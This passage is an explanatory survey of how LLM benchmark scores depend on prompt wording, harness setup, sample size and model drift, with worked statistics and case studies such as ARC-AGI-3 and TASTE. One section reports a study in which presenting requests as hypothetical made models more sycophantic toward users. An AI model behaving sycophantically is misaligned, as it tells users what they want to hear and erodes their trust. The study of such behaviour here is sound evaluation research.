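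The consistency measure that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used is just as strict, because one different answer out of 24 makes a question inconsistent. Unlike Thakur and colleagues, they compared each model's consistency with what it would be if its errors fell at random. Random errors would give a consistency of between 33% and 54% at accuracies like those on IMDB, and almost zero at accuracies below about 80%. The models' actual consistency was higher by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Their errors were therefore concentrated on certain questions, and they answered most of the others reliably.

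### Strong models have more correct answers to lose

Thakur and colleagues base their conclusion about the best models on the difference between losses and gains. Losses are the questions that a model got right in the original wording and wrong in some other, and gains are the reverse. This difference rose almost in a straight line with the reported score (a correlation of 0.98). But the reported score is part of the difference:

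losses − gains = (reported − worst) − (best − reported) = 2 × reported − (best + worst)

Some of the correlation is therefore automatic. A model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from rewording but can lose up to 95, while a model that scores 10% can gain up to 90 and lose at most 10.

Dividing the losses by the reported score removes this effect and gives the share of a model's correct answers that failed under at least one rewording. The table lists these shares, calculated from the scores Thakur and colleagues published.

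| Model | Reported score, GSM8K | Worst case, GSM8K | Share lost, GSM8K | Share lost, MMLU | Share lost, MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 60% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 68% | 78% | 84% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 82% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 77% | 74% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 94% | 74% | 100% |
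| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 91% | 71% | 94% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 1.4% | 97% | 88% | 100% |

On both mathematics benchmarks, the strongest models lost the smallest share of their correct answers, which agrees with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. GPT-OSS-20B lost more points than Mistral-7B on GSM8K (56.8 against 45.6), but only because it started with almost twice as many correct answers. The pattern is much weaker on MMLU, where seven of the eight models lost between 71% and 79% of their correct answers, whatever their accuracy.

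Similarly, 81% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers on GSM8K and 83% of Mistral-7B's became correct under at least one rewording. Mistral-7B, the weaker model, gained many more points because it had ten times as many wrong answers to correct.

The table's result for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K looks suspicious. The model did better than the older Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, but almost 40 points worse on GSM8K, the easier of the two mathematics benchmarks. A fault in the test setup, such as a limit that cut off the model's replies, seems more likely than a real weakness in school arithmetic. If so, some of its changes from right to wrong answers may not have been caused by the wording.

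Even on the fairer measure, about 60% of the strongest models' correct GSM8K answers failed under at least one rewording. The models' confidence, which Thakur and colleagues measured as the average probability of the tokens in the original answer, only partly predicted which answers would fail. When confidence was below 0.85, 38.1% of correct answers failed after rewording, compared with 18.5% when it was 0.95 or more.

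### Were the questions still the same?

These losses count as sensitivity to wording only if the rewordings kept the questions' meaning. The most harmful kind of rewording turned a problem into a series of smaller questions and made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong. Thakur and colleagues illustrate it with a problem about four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm thick, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. Phi-4 gave the correct total, 188 mm, for the original, a polite version and a version about an artist's studio.

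The fourth version begins by asking how much thinner the third book is than the second, and then how thick the third book is. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The paper prints only part of this version, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version also lacks them, Phi-4 was right, and the checking model should have discarded the question. Phi-4's result on it would then not show how the model handles paraphrases, because the question's content had changed along with its wording.

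No person checked the rewordings or the verdicts on the answers, but Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment using other language models to write and check the rewordings and judge the answers. Average losses fell from 45.9% of questions to between 34% and 36%, while the order of the tested models from most to least fragile hardly changed. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the losses, though all the language models used to run the experiment could still make the same mistakes.

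The experiment by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues has nearly the opposite weakness, because it varied the wording very little. Each dataset had only two versions of the template, and the questions themselves stayed the same apart from the noise. Most of the 24 configurations changed the format, the examples or the temperature. The results are good evidence that models are steady under small changes to the prompt on easy tasks, but weaker evidence that they stay steady when someone else words the question.

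The figure of 92.4% also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and across that range almost any measure of reliability would follow accuracy closely. Models with nearly the same accuracy could still differ a lot in consistency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one 56%.

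### Lower scores in almost the same order

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a larger experiment on how average scores change when only the question is reworded. It covers 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, and the answer options stayed in the same order. The researchers then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing either the original or one of its paraphrases for every question.

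Most models scored lower on these versions than on the original. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did worse, five did about the same and one did better. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase, compared with about 59% on the original wording, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same questions. This drop of about five points is much smaller than a 74.7-point gap because it is a difference between averages rather than extremes.

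The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The rank correlation was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5% of pairs of models changed places. The models' original average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart to swap. The result is therefore weaker evidence that two models with similar scores would keep their order.

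The ranking of models stays the same when a rewording lowers every model's score by a similar amount. Thakur and colleagues found some direct evidence that rewordings affect models similarly. They ranked the kinds of rewording by how much each lowered a given model's score, and the rankings for pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.77. Format changes affect models less consistently. Sclar and colleagues found that models agreed on which format was better only slightly more often than chance. A comparison between models may therefore hold more reliably when the questions are reworded than when their format changes.

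Scores may have fallen because the models had seen the original questions in training. If so, the drop should be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to spread across the internet. It did tend to be larger on those benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant. Errors in the paraphrases could also lower the scores, and the researchers say they still need to be checked manually.

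The same experiment shows why consistency alone is a poor measure of quality. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the correlation was negative (−0.51). The researchers found it puzzling that the most consistent models were also most often wrong, but their table of scores suggests a likely explanation. Four of the weakest models had the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if they always chose the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent even though their answers didn't depend on the questions.

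Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce a similar case from ToRR, a benchmark on reading tables. Of the 14 models tested on its financial questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the lowest accuracy (4%) and the highest consistency score.

### Larger models and changes of format

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models with two leading models of early 2025. It used the same kinds of format change as FormatSpread and measured the spread in scores between the best and worst formats.

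| Model | Accuracy | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |

*Averages over ten tasks.*

The larger models were much steadier, but accuracy doesn't explain why. GPT-4.1 was only two points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on these tasks, and its spread was about a sixth as large. DeepSeek V3 was by far the most accurate of the four but slightly less steady than GPT-4.1. This counts against the view of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that skill at the task matters more than the model.

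Further training can also improve accuracy without making models less sensitive to format. Seleznyov and colleagues trained eight small models on examples in many different formats. Accuracy rose considerably, but its spread across formats became significantly smaller in only one model and larger in another.

The scoring method may account for part of the difference between small and large models. The accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across formats of about 16 points when the researchers required a written reply to match the correct answer exactly, but only about 1.5 points when they ranked the options by probability. Small models may lose more under exact matching because they follow instructions about the form of the answer less closely.

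On individual tasks, the spread for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 could still reach eight to ten points, enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, to an average of 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

### Current models and the rest of the setup

None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026. For those models, the clearest evidence of sensitivity comes from changing the evaluation setup while keeping the questions the same.

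The organisation ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, in March 2026. At each step, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

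*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 81.2% in the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in an adapted setup.

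The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had a record of its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also cut off the oldest part.

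OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the record becomes too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar adapted setup, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. In the standard setup, the model must decide what to write in its notes.

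Zeng and colleagues went further and had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The same model therefore has three very different scores on the same public set of games.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, long records summarised | 38.3% |
| Model writes and tests a program of the game | 95.4% |

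The last score has a slight advantage over the others because, when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result.

One part of the setup can also change how much another part matters. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Across those levels, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup. Someone who had tried only the standard setup would have concluded that the model's success depended heavily on reasoning effort.

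The setup also affects comparisons between developers. In the figures Faisal gives, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard setup and by 2.5 points when both use an adapted one. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard setup shows how models compare through the same simple interface, while the adapted setup shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

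Deleting a player's plans after every move makes a game harder, so these differences aren't evidence of sensitivity to wording. People would do worse under that rule too, whereas a neutral change of phrasing removes nothing the model was relying on. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a very capable model can lose 30 points when the setup changes, but it is still unknown whether the same model would lose two points or ten if someone reworded a set of questions.

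User reports suggest that phrasing still matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is most useful to people who know how to ask. This impression comes from everyday use, where requests are often vague, while most benchmark questions leave much less to interpret.

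### Rewording tests of honesty and flattery

Researchers use prompts to measure alignment as well as capability. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as people intend, for example by telling the truth. A model's honesty or flattery might well depend on the tone of a request, whereas the correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same however someone words it.

A small group of AI safety trainees studied this in a five-day project in 2026. They took seven prompts from three tests of honesty, persuasion attempts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and had a language model write 26 variations. Some variations only added typing errors or changed the layout, while others changed the tone or framing. The trainees ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times on 14 models, and used language models to judge the responses.

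The results were noisy. More capable models were not clearly steadier than less capable ones, and changes of tone did not clearly affect answers more than typing errors did. Repeated runs showed how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between identical runs, so wording probably had some effect. The evidence was weaker in the other two tests.

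Only one variation, presenting the request as hypothetical, had a consistent effect. It made models more sycophantic. The effect was smaller in more capable models, but a few weak Llama models produced most of that trend. With 26 variations and three tests, one such pattern could easily arise by chance, and this one is based on three prompts. A hypothetical request may also deserve a different reply from a real one, in which case the trainees had changed more than the wording.

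## What can a small set of questions establish?

Many cognitive-style benchmarks have only a few dozen items. A model snapshot that answers 30 of 40 false-belief items correctly would probably get a different score on another 40 items of the same kind, even with the same prompt format. The size of the difference depends mainly on the number of items, but also on how the researcher chose them.

### The standard error of a score

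Suppose the snapshot would answer a share p of all comparable items correctly, and a researcher picks n of those items at random. Each answer scores 1 or 0, with an average of p. A correct answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance) of one answer is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When items are independent, their variances add up. The number of correct answers therefore has a variance of np(1 − p), and dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root:

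SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Researchers don't know p, so they usually use the observed score instead. For 30 out of 40, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or 6.8 points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 75% plus or minus 13 points, or 62% to 88%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain p.

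The interval excludes 50%, so the snapshot probably did better than chance. But its failure rate on such items could be more than a third or as low as one in eight. A score of 75% on 1,000 items would have an interval of plus or minus 2.7 points. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items.

### What are the items a sample of?

This calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the assumption explicit by treating a benchmark's questions as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The standard error then applies to the underlying skill the benchmark tests as well as to its particular questions.

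The assumption is reasonable when a program generates the items or a researcher samples them from a large bank of exam questions. It often fails for hand-written psychology items. A researcher who writes 40 stories about moved objects has no list to draw from and will probably reuse the same few plots. At best, the interval then applies to other stories the same person would write in the same way.

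Selecting items by their results biases the score. If a researcher writes 60 stories and keeps the 40 that an earlier model got wrong, the score will be too low for such stories in general, and the confidence interval will be centred on the wrong number. Adding more items chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

Some claims concern only the 40 items themselves. The choice of items then adds no uncertainty, but the replies may still vary from run to run. Miller separates the two sources by writing the score on item i as xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that item over many runs and εᵢ is the luck of one run. If the model answers each item K times, the variance of the benchmark score is

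(Var(x) + average Var(ε) / K) / n

Repeated runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average Var(ε) is 1/6. Two runs per item lower the total variance by a third and four runs lower it by half, but no number of runs can lower it by more than two thirds. Asking 40 items ten times each gives 400 answers, but treating them as independent items would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

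Setting the temperature to zero removes random variation between runs, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. At zero, a model that got a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one that got it right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. If the questions again range evenly in difficulty, this triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance before the change.

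### Twenty out of twenty

The usual formula can fail badly on small sets. If a model answers 20 of 20 items correctly, the observed score is 1, so the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20), which is zero. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the model never fails. For 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

A model with accuracy p gets every item right on a 20-item test with probability p²⁰. This probability falls to 5% when p is 0.861, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% (a one-sided 95% limit). To bring that limit below 1%, the model would have to answer 299 items without a mistake.

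Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the problem also affects scores that aren't perfect. They simulated 80,000 benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and known true accuracies, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow.

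The formula fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the same score whose accuracy is in doubt. A lucky run of correct answers raises the score and also makes it look more precise. The Wilson interval avoids this by checking each possible value of p with the standard error that belongs to that value, and keeping those that satisfy

|score − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.84, for example, the standard error on 20 items is 8.2 points, so a score of 100% is just within 1.96 standard errors. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Updating on the results gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + correct answers and 1 + wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities but tends to be wider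 than necessary.

| 95% interval | 30 of 40 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 62% to 88% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 60% to 86% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 60% to 86% | 84% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 59% to 87% | 83% to 100% |

For the 40 false-belief items, the choice of method moves the interval's limits by only two or three percentage points, which would rarely change a conclusion. The choice matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%, which strong models often get on simple psychological tasks. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the old formula on a small set.

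### Many items from a few scenarios

Researchers often make a benchmark larger by writing several versions of each item. Someone might start with 12 scenarios, such as the one about Anna's keys, and write 16 passages from each by changing who sees what and the final question. That gives 192 passages, but a model that has trouble with one scenario is likely to fail several of its passages.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two passages from the same scenario, and m the number of passages per scenario. The variance of a scenario's average score includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent items, this multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

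design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, and the 192 passages provide about as much information as 35 independent items. A score of 75% would then have an interval of plus or minus 14 points, slightly wider than the interval for 40 unrelated items. Writing more passages for the same 12 scenarios would add little precision, because they can never provide more information than 12 / 0.3 = 40 independent items. Getting much more precision requires new scenarios.

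Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. Miller recommends the clustered standard error for grouped questions. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and the term is positive when both results are above average or both are below.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
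| DROP | A passage to read | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage to read | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

*Standard errors in points.*

The ratio is the square root of the design effect, so the 2,500 questions of MGSM gave only as much information as about 700 independent ones. With ten versions of each question, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question, close to the 0.3 assumed for the passages.

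Other benchmarks have very different correlations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated one of about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of a school maths problem from one template by changing its details. For SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, it was only about 0.03. The value makes a large difference to the 192 passages:

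| Correlation within a scenario | Independent items the 192 passages are worth | 95% interval around 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | ± 6 points |
| 0.03 | 132 | ± 7 points |
| 0.3 | 35 | ± 14 points |
| 0.74 | 16 | ± 21 points |
| 1 | 12 | ± 25 points |

Qiu also showed that ignoring the grouping can make the usual confidence interval too narrow. A small Qwen model answered many sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the interval contained the true score 99% of the time. When the problems came from ten templates, with ten versions of each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The interval stayed almost the same width, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

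Clustered standard errors can fail when there are only a few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they also gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because one group contains no information about how much groups differ. Qiu then estimated the correlation within groups from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widened the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. For average accuracy, the widened intervals contained the true value between 93% and 98% of the time. A researcher with 12 scenarios has a similar problem, and might do better to use a correlation from a larger set of stories than to estimate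 one from 12.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second snapshot answers 26 of the same 40 false-belief items correctly, four fewer than the first. If the two scores had come from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and the first snapshot's 10-point lead would have an interval of plus or minus 20 points.

Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, because both tend to find the same items hard. Say that both models got 24 items right and 8 wrong, only the first got another 6 right, and only the second got the remaining 2. The items on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If b is the share that only the first model got right and c the share that only the second did, the standard error of the difference is

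SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Here b is 0.15 and c is 0.05, so the interval shrinks to plus or minus 14 points, which still includes zero. For so few items, an exact version of McNemar's test is safer. It treats the eight disagreements as coin flips and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 6 to 2, which is 29%. Even a split of 7 to 1 would not be significant at the usual 5% level, so all eight disagreements would have to favour the same model.

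A power calculation shows in advance how many items a comparison needs. Let d be the share of items on which the models disagree and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

These sample sizes allow a 5% risk of a false alarm (z = 1.96) and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84). If two models answer the same items and disagree on 20% of them, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620 items. A 10-point difference takes about 150, and a 2-point difference about 3,900. If each model answers a different set of items and they score 75% and 70%, detecting that 5-point difference takes about 1,250 items per model. These figures assume independent items. Passages written from the same scenario are not independent, so a researcher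 who writes several from each scenario needs more items.

The formula also applies to one model tested under two prompts. In the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, a single rewording changed the result on about 20% of questions, so a study would need about 620 questions to detect a 5-point effect of that rewording.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969. The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the correct value is 1/12, because each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24. This correction lowers the number of questions to 727. The example also assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary between runs. With one sampled reply per question, and as much variation between runs as in Miller's earlier example, the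 number rises to about 3,600. For sampled replies, 1,000 questions may therefore be too few to detect a 3-point difference.

Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find about two differences on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, correcting for all 36 comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were no longer statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores and couldn't compare the models question by question, which might have confirmed some of those gaps.

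### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. For each item in the benchmark, a model chooses the better of two proposals. The correct answer is the proposal that a researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

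On the benchmark's 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues describe this as narrowly above chance, but a model needs 56 correct pairs, or 61%, to differ significantly from chance in a two-sided exact test at the 5% level.

The number of models weakens the result further. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the highest score would be about 60% on average. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The ranking on TASTE therefore looks much as it would if none of the models could do the task.

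This doesn't prove that Fable 5 was guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated the proposals one at a time. But 12 points is only 11 of the 92 pairs. In the usual approximation, a net gain of 11 would just pass the 5% significance threshold if 28 verdicts changed between the two effort levels, but not if 40 did. The second rise comes from the same pairs, so it doesn't independently confirm the first.

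The pairs aren't independent either. They come from only 50 proposals, four of which appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of those four can get up to ten pairs wrong. Without those 40 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the correct answers. The interval of 50% to 70% is therefore probably too narrow. A design effect of 2, for instance, would widen it to between 46% and 74%.

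Each model judged every pair of proposals four times, in each order with and without the research question that prompted them. Baig and colleagues averaged the four stated probabilities into one verdict per pair. This was sensible because swapping the proposals moved Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability by an average of 24 points, and repeating the same prompt moved it by 19. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Averaging reduces this noise, but the sample still contains only 92 pairs.

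In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one scored below it. These scores are good evidence that the models don't yet match the researchers' judgments as well as other researchers do. A score of 50% has an interval of about 40% to 60%, which is well below the 77% estimated for people, and that estimate is uncertain by about nine points either way.

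The rerun can't show that the newer models are worse judges than Fable 5, because the intervals for 50% and 60% overlap widely. A paired comparison would help less than usual, because two models that are both close to guessing may disagree on half of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the comparison could then reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

With 92 pairs, a score below 50% would be hard to explain by guessing only if 36 pairs or fewer were correct, about 39%. Collecting more replies per pair can help, but the analysis has to account for replies to the same pair being related. Four replies per pair make 368 verdicts, and treating those as independent would make a score of 44% look significantly below chance. If the replies are averaged into one verdict per pair, 44% is well within the range that guessing could produce.

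If a model really does score below chance, it must be using some preference that conflicts with the researchers'. The original results suggest a preference for proposals that answer the research question well. The researchers instructed the models not to focus on this, but the models often did. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and 16 of the 19 models scored 36% or less on these pairs when they could see the question. When Baig and colleagues hid it, the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs per model. With so few pairs, this explanation is plausible but still needs testing on a larger set.

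A small benchmark can detect a large enough effect. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, used eight open-ended research tasks to measure how efficiently models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval excludes 1, so the eight tasks support the claim that the model beat this human baseline, but its advantage could be as small as 15% or more than fourfold.

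## Is a hosted model still the same model a few months later?

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and researchers use it by sending a prompt with the model's name. They can't see which model is running under that name. If its behaviour changes while the name stays the same, which researchers call drift, a score from June may no longer apply in August.

The best-known evidence that hosted models change over time comes from GPT-4 in 2023. It also shows how easily a change in a model's usual behavior can be mistaken for a loss of ability.

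### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers in that test were prime. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%, although neither knows anything about primes. Let h be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and f the share of composites (numbers with other divisors) that it calls prime. Then

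accuracy on primes alone = h

accuracy on an equal mix of primes and composites = (h + 1 − f) / 2

A model that ignores the number answers "prime" equally often for primes and composites, so h = f and its accuracy on the even mix is 50%, however often it answers "prime". On primes alone, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the default answer had changed, and that all four versions were equally bad at the task and were guessing.

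Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, using 500 primes and 500 composites. On these numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version still recognised only 12 of the 500 primes, and it called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (The paper gives 99.7%, but its two component figures, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) The June score is about what guessing would give, but the March score looks like real skill, which seems to contradict the critics.

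### Where the 84% could have come from

Chen and colleagues asked the models to think step by step and found that the June version of GPT-4 ignored this request. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that finding, so the prompts don't explain the disagreement. The two sides differed in their choice of composite numbers.

Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. About 56% of those are even and another 11% end in 5, so the last digit alone is enough to identify two thirds of them as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor removed such shortcuts by using only products of two primes, neither below 30.

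The table compares GPT-4 with a simple rule that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and gives the same answer for every other number.

| | Primes only | Primes and random composites | Composites without small factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-digit rule, default "prime" | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | Almost all wrong |
| Last-digit rule, default "composite" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
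| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | Almost all right |

*Share of correct answers. The scores for the rule are expected values.*

Changing only the default answer would lower the rule's score on the mixed set from 84% to 50%, almost exactly as GPT-4's score fell. Some of GPT-4's replies also fit the rule, though none of this proves that GPT-4 followed it. In March it correctly called 16,450 and 9,175 composite, but it wrongly wrote that 3 does not divide 4,323 (3 × 1,441 = 4,323). For 19,997, it listed the possible factors and said that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

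The critics were therefore wrong to say that the March version only guessed, because it could pick out many easy composites. But they were probably right on the main point, that a score of 84% on these numbers is weak evidence that a model can test whether a number is prime. The fall to 51.1% could have happened without any loss of that ability.

### The model stopped showing its work

The two snapshots also responded differently to the request for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out the request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap between the versions therefore appeared only when the prompt asked for reasoning.

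A second task in the revised paper shows this more clearly. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 35.2% |
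| Prompt doesn't ask for it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The correct count ranged up to four, so the March version probably didn't score 83.6% by always giving the same answer. It evidently could do this task when it reasoned. The June version gave only a final answer even when the prompt asked for steps, but it did slightly better than the March version when the prompt didn't ask for them. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour, although they don't show whether a different instruction would have made the June version reason.

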